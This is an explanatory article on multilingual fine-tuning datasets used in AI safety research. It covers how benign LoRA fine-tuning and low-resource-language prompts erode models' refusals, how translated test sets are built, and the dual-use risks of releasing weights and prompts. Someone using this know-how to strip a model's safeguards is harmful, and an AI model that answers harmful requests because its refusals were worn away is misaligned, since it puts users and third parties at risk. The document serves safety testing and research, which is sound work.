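# Open multilingual fine-tuning datasets for AI safety research and their dual-use risks

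## Fine-tuning, refusals and languages other than English

An open multilingual fine-tuning dataset is a public collection of training examples with the same questions and answers in several languages. Safety researchers build these datasets from harmless material to study how ordinary fine-tuning changes how likely a language model is to answer harmful requests, and whether the change differs between languages. To measure the change, they also need test prompts made up of harmful requests in the same languages.

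In June 2026 Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues published a training set and a test set with their paper *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. The training set, Multilingual-Benign-Tune, has 1,000 everyday prompts and answers in English, with translations into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. The test set, SORRY-Bench-Multilingual, contains the 440 prompts of SORRY-Bench, an existing English test of refusals, translated into the same eight languages. Seven of the eleven authors work at the Oxford Internet Institute. Hawkins also held a post at Google DeepMind during the work, and Google makes Gemma, one of the three model families in the study. The two purposes given in the impact statement are further research into multilingual safety and more rigorous safety testing by developers before they deploy a model.

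### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text. This stage, called pretraining, uses a very large body of writing, and each step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token (a word or piece of a word) more probable. Nothing at this stage teaches the model to refuse, and a likely continuation of a harmful question may well be an answer to it.

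Models learn to refuse in a later stage, post-training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, name instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as its two most common techniques. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with the answers they want, which can be refusals when the request is harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the chat model to give answers that the second model scores highly. This makes refusals more likely where people prefer them.

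Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives it a tendency to refuse, stored in the same weights as its grammar and factual knowledge. Anything that changes those weights, including fine-tuning, can therefore change its refusals. A company that runs a model as a service can add filters around it, but a downloaded open model comes without them.

### What fine-tuning and LoRA change

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, to adapt it to a task or language. Qi and colleagues write the procedure as an optimisation. Let θ stand for the weights of the original model, and let each of the m training examples consist of a system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions to the model), a user's message uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ. Fine-tuning looks for the change in weights Δθ that minimises

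−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where p is the probability that the changed model gives to the target answer. In words, training makes the new answers as probable as it can. The sum runs over the new examples only. It has no term for the old refusals, so they survive only as far as the update happens to leave them alone.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For one weight matrix of the model the method amounts to

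W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

Here W is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns, and W′ is the matrix that the adapted model uses. Training changes only B, which has d rows and r columns, and A, which has r rows and k columns. The rank r is chosen to be far smaller than d or k. The factor α/r, where α is a constant, scales BA. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is initially zero and training begins from an exact copy of the original model.

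A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries; at rank 16, A and B together have 131,072, less than one per cent of that. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Users can keep this small file, called an adapter, separate from the model or add it permanently to the weights.

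Although W stays fixed, the adapted model computes its answers with W′, so its refusals can change. The ratio α/r therefore matters in safety experiments. Hawkins and colleagues chose a strong setting, α/r = 8, so that the models would adapt quickly to little data, and repeated part of the work at a lower value of 2 as a more cautious setting.

### Why small teams fine-tune for their own languages

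With LoRA, a team can fine-tune a model without a data centre. According to *Learning from Mutants* (2026), a paper on small models for checking software, a variant that compresses the frozen weights fits a 65-billion-parameter model onto a single 48-gigabyte graphics processor, and a consumer-grade card can comfortably handle models a tenth of that size. *TharuChat* (2026) describes a model for Tharu, a language of Nepal and northern India. Its developers designed the training to run on one 16-gigabyte processor of a type offered by free or cheap cloud services, because most researchers in the two countries lack access to high-end clusters. *LLiMba* (2026) reports a similar project for Sardinian that used a 3-billion-parameter model and one processor.

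These teams want a large change in behaviour. The TharuChat developers put adapters on all the linear layers and doubled the weight of the update (α/r = 2) to overcome the model's strong bias towards Hindi. An update strong enough to overcome that bias may also displace other behaviours.

Businesses fine-tune models to build products. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) describe a typical case in which a company wants a customer-support assistant that can answer in English, Korean and Chinese. It fine-tunes Tiny Aya Global, an open multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on its own harmless data. They observe that safety checks after such fine-tuning often cover only English or the training languages.

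### Two findings from 2023

The June 2026 release joins two lines of research that both go back to 2023 and to models long since replaced.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used general instruction datasets. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after one epoch (one pass through the data), and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers rated 5, the most harmful score, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect. Qi and colleagues offered two explanations and did not decide between them. New training may overwrite old training (catastrophic forgetting), or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training for the first weakens the second. Higher learning rates and smaller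 batches generally made the damage worse, which suggests that it depends partly on how carefully a team trains.

Later results are more mixed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four newer open models on harmless English tasks with checkable answers. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common again. By the last epoch, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about where they had started, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had become safer, and only the smallest, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, had become more harmful on average. The choice of test and automatic judge could also change the conclusion. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore weaken refusals, but not reliably or by a predictable amount.

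The other line of research concerns language. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) created MultiJail by having native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages. They sorted the languages by their share of a large web archive. Low-resource languages are generally those with little text or labelled data available for training. Deng and colleagues applied the term to languages with less than 0.1% of the archive, which were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

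| Share of unsafe answers, 2023 | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |

They attributed this to safety training, which had concentrated on English, whereas pretraining had included text in all of a model's languages. The imbalance persisted. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and adversarial testing.

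The pattern no longer holds for every model. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on 61 configurations (models with particular sampling settings) from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. GPT models often still failed most in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 configurations, including all 16 Grok configurations, failed most in English. Grok failed to understand the question in only 2.2% of its responses, so incomprehension is unlikely to explain why it looked safer in the other languages.

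Those are commercial models. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied open models that a small team might adapt. They took a model's average internal state on harmful English prompts, subtracted its average on harmless ones, and treated the difference as the model's English refusal signal. They then measured how much of that signal harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was under 10% in nearly all cases. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27%. These results give a reason to doubt that refusals learned in English transfer automatically to other languages, but they do not prove that the models would comply, since the study measured internal states and not answers.

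### The cross-lingual blind spot

Neither line of research had shown how harmless fine-tuning in one language affects refusals in another. Hawkins and colleagues measure this effect using the compliance rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. Safety drift is a change in this rate after fine-tuning, in either direction.

A safety check in one language can miss drift in another. After one epoch of fine-tuning on the Portuguese version of the harmless data, Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, complied with four times as many harmful prompts as before when tested in Portuguese. In English, its compliance generally fell after fine-tuning in other languages. A team that tuned the model for Portuguese users and rechecked it only in English would have missed this increase. The study has no pass mark, so these changes are relative to the model's own starting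 point, and compliance outside English usually started at a lower level.

Testing in the training languages as well does not fully close the gap. When Nikkumbh and colleagues trained Tiny Aya Global on English and Chinese alone, the share of its Korean answers to harmful prompts that a guard flagged still rose. (A guard is a classifier model that labels another model's answers as safe or unsafe.)

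### Benign in content, benign in effect

Researchers call training data benign when the examples contain no harmful content, but training on such data can still make a model much less safe.

A starker case than Alpaca is a set of ten examples that Qi and colleagues wrote to train obedience. None contained toxic material, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of them, yet after GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on them for ten epochs, its answers to 87.3% of the test instructions received the highest harmfulness rating. Training a model to refuse can also make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reports this result for three open models that were fine-tuned with LoRA on about 28,000 multilingual prompts to learn a stronger model's refusals.

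The effect also depends on the model being trained. Fine-tuning on Multilingual-Benign-Tune sharply raised compliance in Gemma-3-1B-IT for every training language except Irish. It lowered compliance in Qwen3-0.6B for every language except Chinese, though that drop may be a sign of general damage to the model. A reviewer can certify a dataset's content by reading every row, but learning its effect requires training a particular model on it and testing that model in more than one language.

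### What a release may contain

Dual-use material can serve both protective and harmful purposes. Being dual-use does not determine its marginal risk, which is the harm its release adds beyond what is already possible with available tools and data. Publications in this field may contain four kinds of material, each dual-use in a different way.

Harmless training rows contain no dangerous information, and they let researchers compare languages under matched conditions. Any concern is about the effect of training on them, because someone could use them to try to weaken a model's refusals.

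*Harmful test prompts* are questions that come without answers. A developer in Denmark can use the Danish ones to test a product before launch, but a malicious user can also take requests to try from the same list.

*Model answers* are the tested models' replies. Others can use them to check whether the automatic judge was right, which they could not do from a percentage alone. Some answers may contain the harmful information itself, although Nikkumbh and colleagues caution that flagging an answer does not show that it is usable.

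Publishing *fine-tuned weights*, as a whole model or as an adapter, lets others repeat a test on exactly the same model. It also lets anyone download a model with weakened safeguards and use it immediately, without any training. The published weights can just as well be those of a model whose safeguards have been repaired.

Hawkins and colleagues published their training rows, test prompts and code. Nikkumbh and colleagues published answers, the guard's labels for them, adapters, and one final model whose training data included examples of refusals.

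## How the translated training data and test prompts are made

Hawkins and colleagues translated their training rows and test prompts by machine and had native speakers check the translations. The test prompts were checked much more thoroughly than the training rows. The more closely the versions in different languages match, the more an experiment that uses them can prove about language.

### Generating and translating the training rows

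Hawkins and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to write the 1,000 English rows, giving it the Dolly dataset as seed data (examples to imitate). Each row has an instruction, a response and, where the instruction needs one, an input text. People wrote the examples in Dolly. *Bactrian-X* (Li, Koto and colleagues, 2023), which presents a far larger multilingual dataset based partly on Dolly, describes it as 15,000 instructions from thousands of employees of the company Databricks.

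The team then checked the rows by hand to make sure none contained toxic language or discussed potentially harmful subjects. A row about poisons might change a model's refusals even if the answer was responsible. With no such rows in the data, any drift must have another cause.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also translated the rows into the eight other languages, which brings the set to 9,000 rows. Hawkins and colleagues chose the languages for variety. The languages use four scripts and differ in how much data is available online. On a published scale from 0 to 5, Chinese and Spanish are at level 5 and Irish is at level 2.

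For seven of the languages, the instruction to Gemini was simply to translate the three fields in their original structure and output nothing else. Hindi needed a second attempt because a reviewer noticed that the translations kept many English words. The revised instruction describes a reader who knows no English and cannot read the Latin alphabet. It requires everyday words instead of formal ones, and Devanagari, the Hindi script, for names and acronyms.

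This improved the Hindi rows but made them less comparable with the rest. The short instruction does not specify a style, so a model trained on the Greek rows learns Gemini's default style, while a model trained on the Hindi rows learns a deliberately colloquial one. Hawkins and colleagues did not test whether this difference in style affects refusals. That would be worth knowing because Hindi was the training language that raised English compliance most in Gemma-3-1B-IT, the model with the largest drift.

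### What a review of 100 rows can show

Native speakers read a random tenth of each translated set, or 100 rows per language. They rated a row accurate if the instruction, input and response all kept their meaning, partly accurate if it had small errors, such as a word left in English, and inaccurate if any of the three fields had the wrong meaning. The reviewers met to agree on how to apply these rules.

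| Language | Inaccurate | Partly accurate | Accurate | Data level (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 17% | 26% | 57% | 2 |
| Tagalog | 2% | 39% | 59% | 3 |
| Spanish | 1% | 27% | 72% | 5 |
| Greek | 2% | 22% | 76% | 3 |
| Hindi | 1% | 20% | 79% | 4 |
| Danish | 2% | 17% | 81% | 3 |
| Portuguese | 1% | 13% | 86% | 4 |
| Chinese | 1% | 12% | 87% | 5 |

Tagalog and Irish had almost the same share of fully accurate rows, but nearly all the faults in Tagalog were small, while about one in six Irish rows had the wrong meaning.

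The reviewers left 900 rows per language unread, so these figures carry sampling error. If a share p of all rows is inaccurate, the chance of finding k inaccurate rows among n is

C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k rows from n. The exact 95% interval leaves out every value of p that would give a count as low as the observed one, or as high, less than 2.5% of the time. For 1 error in 100 rows, the upper end of the interval is the p that solves

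(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.025,

which is 5.4%. The lower end is 0.03%. For 17 errors, the same method gives an interval from 10.2% to 25.8%. In a set of 1,000 rows this means up to about 54 wrong rows in Chinese, and somewhere between 100 and 260 in Irish. (Both intervals are slightly too wide, because the formula assumes a very large set and the reviewers read a tenth of a small one.)

The review therefore shows that the Chinese set is not as bad as the Irish one, but one Chinese row in twenty could still be wrong. It also cannot rank the seven better languages by error rate, because 2 errors in 100 rows give an interval from 0.2% to 7.0%, which is close to the interval for 1 error. To show that fewer than 1% of rows were wrong, a reviewer would have to read about 370 of them without finding an error.

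The 15-point gap between Chinese and Spanish in fully accurate rows has a 95% interval of about 4 to 26 points, so it is too large to attribute to the choice of rows. But different people read the two languages, and Hawkins and colleagues report no measure of agreement between readers of the same language. A stricter Spanish reader would explain the lower Spanish score as easily as worse translation would, and it would be odd if Gemini really translated less well into Spanish than into Danish.

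Irish was the only training language that did not sharply raise compliance in Gemma-3-1B-IT, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that poor translation could explain the low scores of the Irish-tuned models. Among the other languages, they saw no clear relation between translation accuracy and the effect on safety. This is weak evidence that translation errors don't matter, because only 1% or 2% of the rows in each of those languages were wrong, which left little variation to compare.

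### The test prompts

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2025) created the English original of the test set, *SORRY-Bench*, to correct an imbalance in earlier tests, which had more than three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm. They merged the topic lists of ten existing datasets and used GPT-4 to sort their prompts into the merged list. Four of the authors reviewed every prompt that did not fit and revised the list, repeating this until all four agreed that no more changes were needed.

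The final list has 44 topics with ten prompts each. The team wrote new prompts for topics that had too few in the older datasets, and only 26 of the 440 are identical to earlier prompts. All 440 are commands, such as a request to write an insult.

Nineteen of the topics concern help with crimes and other legal wrongs, and five concern hate speech. Another fifteen are "potentially inappropriate", such as promoting a religion or a political belief. The last five cover advice that a model may not be qualified to give, such as medical or legal advice. Every topic has the same weight, so answering ten legal questions raises the compliance rate as much as answering ten requests about terrorism.

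Xie and colleagues had already published 20 variants of the prompts, five of them in other languages (French, Chinese, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam). Only Chinese is also one of the eight languages in SORRY-Bench-Multilingual.

Hawkins and colleagues could not translate the test prompts in the same way as the training rows because language models often refused to translate them in early trials, so the team used Google Translate. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes a worse problem during the development of SafetyBench, a test in Chinese and English. ChatGPT refused to translate some of the unsafe content and sometimes modified unsafe answers, and the developers switched to Baidu's translation service. Altered items are harder to notice than refusals because they still look like valid rows, but they test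 something milder than the original.

Native speakers then read all 440 prompts in their language and rewrote any whose meaning was wrong. The extra effort makes sense because errors in test prompts directly affect the results. For example, if a mistranslation makes a harmful request harmless, answering it is not a safety failure.

Hawkins and colleagues do not report how many prompts the reviewers rewrote, but a similar project gives an idea of the likely number. For *All Languages Matter* (2023), Wang, Tu and colleagues built XSafety, a test with 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages. They also started with Google Translate, then paid professional translators $3,000 for two rounds of proofreading. The first round changed 15.5% of the translations and the second changed another 3.4%. SORRY-Bench-Multilingual had one round, so if its reviewers missed errors at the same rate, a second round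 would change about 15 of the 440 prompts in each language.

Wang and colleagues finally inspected a random 10% of the data, or 2,800 of 28,000 rows, and passed more than 99% of the sample. The Multilingual-Benign-Tune review also covered 10% of the rows, but precision depends on the number of rows read and hardly at all on their share of the dataset. If 28 of the 2,800 rows had errors, the 95% interval for the error rate would be only about 0.7% to 1.4%. However, the reported pass rate combines all languages, so one language could have a much higher error rate than the rest.

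Native speakers translated the MultiJail prompts without using machine translation. Deng and colleagues took 15 of the English prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from an Anthropic collection. A separate group of speakers checked a random subset of the translations, with a target pass rate above 97%. Datasets described as "translated" can thus involve very different amounts of human work, and later papers do not always distinguish them. For instance, *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) wrongly describes MultiJail as machine-translated.

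### What matching rows control for

A parallel dataset has the same subjects, tasks and number of examples in each language, so differences in these cannot explain why a model becomes more compliant after training on one language than on another. If the Danish rows were about cooking and the Greek rows about law, the subject could be the reason a model became more compliant after training on Danish.

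Without such matching, the differences can be very large. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, asked fluent speakers of many languages to write their own prompts and answers. They received 14,597 pairs in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. The average Yoruba answer was about 26 times as long as its prompt, while Japanese answers were shorter than their prompts. A researcher who fine-tuned one model on the Yoruba rows and another on the Japanese rows would be comparing the effects of answer length as well as language.

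Even a perfect translation can differ from the original in token count, because models split text into more tokens when its language was rare in their training. Li and colleagues counted tokens in instructions that they had translated into 51 languages. For LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, the average instruction came to 23 tokens in languages included in its pretraining and 57 in the others. The numbers will be different for newer models, but the principle holds for any parallel dataset. A thousand rows can contain many more training tokens in one language than in another.

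Defects in the test prompts affect measurements of safety drift less than comparisons between languages. Safety drift compares the same model before and after fine-tuning, so a clumsy prompt is equally clumsy both times. A prompt that has become harmless in translation will probably get an answer both times, which makes the measured drift slightly too small. In comparisons between languages, the defects may not cancel out. If the Tagalog prompts are harder to understand than the Spanish ones, the two compliance rates may differ for reasons unrelated to safety. Errors in the training rows do not cancel out either, since they affect the model only after fine-tuning.

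### Where the match fails

Translation errors are the most obvious failure, and their frequency depends heavily on the language and the method. Ning and colleagues had a language model translate English safety prompts without further help, and found errors in 71% of the Bengali rows and 36% of the Malay rows. Their standard was demanding, as a row also had to fit the local culture and keep its harmful intent. A model then rated each translation against these requirements and revised the ones that scored too low, and human annotators reviewed and corrected the output. These steps cut the error rates to 12% for Bengali and 3% for Malay.

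A translation can also be correct but unnatural. Li and colleagues call this "translationese", and avoiding it was one reason they didn't translate the answers in Bactrian-X. The ratings in the Multilingual-Benign-Tune review concern meaning, so a stiff but faithful sentence counts as accurate.

Automatic checks are no better at finding such sentences. Li and colleagues translated 100 instructions per language back into English and measured how closely the wording matched the original. Most languages scored well, and Mongolian scored lowest. But they used Google Translate in both directions, and an English word left untranslated in a Hindi sentence comes back as the same English word, so this check would have missed the fault that the Hindi reviewer noticed.

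Phrasing affects safety results. In IndoSafety, a test for Indonesian languages that Mustafa and Wu cite, models that appeared safe on formal Indonesian prompts gave unsafe answers much more often when prompted in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese or Minangkabau. A machine translation of a written English command is likely to be closer to formal language. Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, 18 made no allowance for dialects or for mixing languages within a sentence.

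The hardest gap to close is harms with no English counterpart, because better translation cannot add a prompt that was never in the original. IndoSafety has seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, the country's founding national philosophy. BengaliMoralBench, which 30 Bengali speakers wrote by hand, includes questions about the difference between zakat (the alms that Islam requires) and voluntary charity. Neither Pancasila nor zakat is among the 44 topics in SORRY-Bench. SORRY-Bench itself points out that hate speech can be a crime in Germany but is often protected in the United States, so what is allowed may differ by country even for topics that exist everywhere.

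It is hard to say how much such prompts would change the results. Mustafa and Wu point to FLAMES, a Chinese test built partly on Chinese philosophical values. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers in 53% of attempts on FLAMES, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese tests. But the FLAMES prompts are also more adversarial, so the cultural content cannot explain the whole difference.

The problem also arises when the originals are not in English, as in XSafety, where 13 of the 14 categories come from a Chinese dataset. Wang and colleagues removed the prompts tied to China, such as one about migrants and crime in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and asked the translators to adapt any sentence that would not express the same harm in the target culture. Removing local prompts makes the languages easier to compare, but limits the test to harms that all ten languages have in common. Adapting a sentence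 makes it fit its own language better but match the other nine versions less exactly.

### Native, machine-made and mixed data

Other open datasets make these trade-offs differently. The table's language counts include English, except for SORRY-Bench-Multilingual, whose English original is a separate release.

| Resource | Use | Size | Languages | Origin of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual-Benign-Tune | Training | 9,000 rows (1,000 per language) | 9 | Model-written English; machine translation; native review of 10% |
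| SORRY-Bench-Multilingual | Testing | 3,520 prompts (440 per language) | 8 | English benchmark; machine translation; native review of every prompt |
| Aya Dataset | Training | 204,114 pairs (79 to 14,597 per language) | 65 | Fluent speakers, writing or editing |
| Bactrian-X | Training | 3.4 million pairs (67,000 per language) | 52 | Machine-translated instructions; ChatGPT answers |
| MultiJail | Testing | 3,150 prompts (315 per language) | 10 | English prompts; human translation |
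| XSafety | Testing | 28,000 prompts (2,800 per language) | 10 | Mostly Chinese prompts; machine translation; two rounds of professional proofreading |
| LinguaSafe | Testing | 45,000 entries | 12 | Native, translated and culturally adapted text |
| RefusEU | Training and testing | Over 4,000 prompts per language, with answers | 12 | Model-written text in each language |

The Aya Dataset is the largest human-made set here. Singh and colleagues ran a year-long volunteer project with 2,997 registered contributors in 119 countries. Contributors wrote 138,844 of the pairs from scratch. The other 65,270 are edited versions of existing pairs. Two thirds of the originals were also contributors' work, and the rest, about a tenth of the dataset, began as machine translations, filled-in templates or rows from an older collection.

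The human-written data was sometimes poor in quality or unrepresentative of a language. One volunteer supplied all the Zulu rows, and another supplied all the Sindhi rows. In twelve languages, five people or fewer wrote everything. A model fine-tuned on data from so few people may pick up their habits along with the language. One contributor also submitted 3,684 rows in English, Somali and Arabic, most of which did not suit the task because they gave a piece of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer.

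Bactrian-X is at the other extreme, with only its instructions translated. Li and colleagues took 52,000 instructions from Alpaca, which a GPT-3.5 model had generated, and the 15,000 from Dolly. They translated these with Google Translate for about $10,000 and had ChatGPT answer each one in its own language for about $3,000 more. The answers to the same question in Tamil and in Arabic are therefore separate texts that may differ in length, content and quality. Native speakers rated samples in six languages and found more than 80% of the answers in Arabic, Indonesian and Chinese satisfactory, but a significant share of those in Tamil and Burmese unsatisfactory. Since fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers, these differences are a serious drawback for anyone who wants to compare languages. Translating the answers instead may introduce translationese. Li and colleagues left the comparison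 of the two methods to later work, and Hawkins and colleagues used only translated answers.

RefusEU applies the same idea to safety prompts. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, had models generate harmful prompts directly in each of twelve European languages from a shared list of topics and styles, so the prompts match across languages in topic and style but not sentence by sentence. To review the data, a researcher read English machine translations of 100 examples per language. In all 1,200 examples, the answer that the dataset marks as preferred was a safe refusal. Krasnodębska and colleagues call this "absolute reliability", which is too strong, because finding no failures in 100 examples is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3.6% in any one language. Reading English translations can also confirm that an answer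 is a refusal, but not whether the original is written in good Latvian, for example.

For LinguaSafe, Ning and colleagues collected harmful text from forums and social media in the target languages, sought out more with the help of native speakers, and added translated and culturally adapted versions of English prompts. They also consulted local laws. Two guard models selected the harmful items from the collected native-language text, so harmful content that these models fail to detect in Malay or Serbian was less likely to enter the test. Mustafa and Wu add that the harm categories are still Western in origin.

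Such mixtures are now the norm. Of the 37 benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review, 25 combine native, translated or synthetic data, eight are fully native, two are fully translated and two are fully synthetic. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. When Mustafa and Wu independently scored a sample of benchmarks for how native their data were, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so they had to tighten the definitions.

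Cost is a large part of why researchers rely on translation. AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions and outside funding. Professionals earned between 19 and 54 dollars an hour to adapt the prompts for another test set, which covers 28 languages. Even then, the sample of speakers can be lopsided. AraSafe has 12,000 prompts from 110 native Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two thirds of those speakers came from Egypt.

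## What harmless fine-tuning does to refusals in nine languages

To test the effect of training on the harmless rows, Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned six open chat models on each language version of Multilingual-Benign-Tune and counted how many harmful prompts each model answered before and after. The models were Gemma-3 (1 and 4 billion parameters), Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion). Models this small are the easiest to adapt and can run on a user's own device.

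The team trained a separate copy of each model for each of the nine languages. They repeated this with three random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in training), and ran everything once with one epoch and once with three. Adding the six original models and 27 copies trained at a more cautious setting gives

6 × 9 × 3 × 2 + 6 + 27 = 357 models.

Each copy answered the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts in English. Copies tuned in another language also answered translated prompts in that language (the local evaluation). The translation model NLLB-200 then translated those answers into English (back-translation) so that SORRY-Bench's English-language judge could label them. Unless stated otherwise, the rates below are averages over three seeds after one epoch. The results cover only English and each copy's tuning language, so there are none for Danish-tuned copies in Greek, for example.

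### A worked example: Gemma-3-1B

Gemma-3-1B drifted furthest of the six.

| Gemma-3-1B tuned in | English prompts, before | English prompts, after | Local prompts, before | Local prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.2% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |

After fine-tuning on the Hindi rows, the model answered about 338 of the 440 English prompts, compared with about 133 before. Fine-tuning on the English rows alone raised English compliance by 35 percentage points, so most of the rise was not due to Hindi. Compared with the English rows, the Hindi rows raised compliance by another 11 points and the Portuguese rows by another 6.5.

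Differences as small as 6.5 points may be due to chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on the same data with five different seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, SORRY-Bench compliance ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. Averaging three seeds reduces this noise but does not remove it, though a rise of 35 points is far larger than the noise.

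Hawkins and colleagues conclude that tuning in another language usually increases compliance with harmful requests more than tuning in English does. They compare ratios, dividing compliance after tuning by compliance before. In two thirds of cases, the ratio in local evaluation was higher than the ratio for the same model tuned and tested in English. For Gemma-3-1B, the ratios are 2.2 in English, 3.4 in Portuguese and 2.5 in Hindi. But compliance rose by 25 percentage points in Hindi, less than the 35 in English. The same rise in percentage points gives a higher ratio when compliance starts lower, and most of the other languages start lower than English. The number of extra harmful answers that users would get depends on the rise in percentage points.

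### How the other models differed

Gemma-3-4B's compliance in Portuguese rose fourfold after Portuguese tuning. Its compliance in English barely changed after English tuning and generally fell after tuning in other languages.

The Llama models showed almost the opposite pattern. Every training language raised English compliance in both models, while local results were mixed. In Llama-3.2-3B, local compliance rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. The training language could also determine whether a model answered a particular request. Llama-3.2-1B refused one English request about violent crime in all three runs after English tuning, but answered it in all three after Chinese tuning.

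Qwen3-0.6B's compliance with harmful prompts fell after tuning in every language except Chinese. The model already answered 83.2% of the harmful English prompts before any tuning, so it had few refusals to lose. Hindi tuning lowered the English rate from 83.2% to 36.5% and the Hindi rate from 42.3% to 4.8%.

Hawkins and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using only the English and Hindi rows and the cautious setting. Much as before, compliance fell in the Qwen models and rose in English for Llama. But English tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's English compliance more than Hindi tuning did, whereas the 1-billion-parameter Llama had drifted more after Hindi tuning at the same setting. Drift therefore also occurs in larger models, but the most damaging tuning language may differ between smaller and larger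 models in the same family.

### Tests for a general change in ability

If fine-tuning damages a model so badly that it can no longer write a coherent answer, it will comply with fewer harmful requests without having become safer. Compliance might also rise because fine-tuning has made a weak model better at following any instruction. Hawkins and colleagues used three further measurements to look for such changes.

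The same judge also scored the share of ordinary, harmless requests that each model answered. Qwen3-0.6B answered fewer of these after tuning, which suggests that the model had partly collapsed. In Gemma-3-1B, the share hardly changed while harmful compliance more than doubled. This is evidence against a general increase in willingness to answer, although the share had little room to rise because chat models already answer most harmless requests. Llama-3.2-3B answered fewer harmless requests and more harmful ones, which neither general damage nor general improvement would explain.

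Hawkins and colleagues also ran TinyMMLU, a shortened English multiple-choice knowledge test. The relation between test scores and compliance differed by model. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose while scores fell. In Gemma-3-4B and both Qwen models, English compliance generally fell while scores rose or stayed level. They conclude that safety drift is largely independent of capability. This is fair for the six models together, but in Gemma-3-1B, the model with the largest drift, copies with higher scores also tended to be more compliant, so a link with capability remains possible for that model.

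The last measurement was perplexity, which captures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N it is

exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

so a lower value means better prediction. English perplexity fell slightly after one epoch, with no sign of damage. On Wikipedia text in the training languages, only Irish tuning caused a consistent change, lowering perplexity in Gemma and Qwen and raising it in Llama. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that low starting rates outside English could mean that the models were improving in those languages as their compliance rose. The perplexity results give this little support, though a model can get better at following Portuguese instructions without getting better at predicting Portuguese encyclopedia text.

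Longer training did produce clear signs of collapse. With three epochs, English compliance stayed near its one-epoch level, while local-language compliance often fell. In a limited trial with five epochs, compliance frequently dropped to zero, which the team attributes to the models losing their abilities.

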